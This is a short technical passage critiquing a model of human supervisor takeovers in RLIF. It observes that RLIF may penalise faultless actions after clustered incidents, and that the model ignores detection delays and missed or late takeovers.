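In this model, even a well-trained supervisor remembers past incidents and has a threshold for taking over that depends on costs. They may take over because of a recent cluster of incidents when the agent's current action is faultless, and RLIF would then penalise that action. But the model assumes that the supervisor sees every incident immediately, and Yan and colleagues leave detection delays to future work. Researchers who used the model to simulate an operator would therefore leave out missed and late takeovers.
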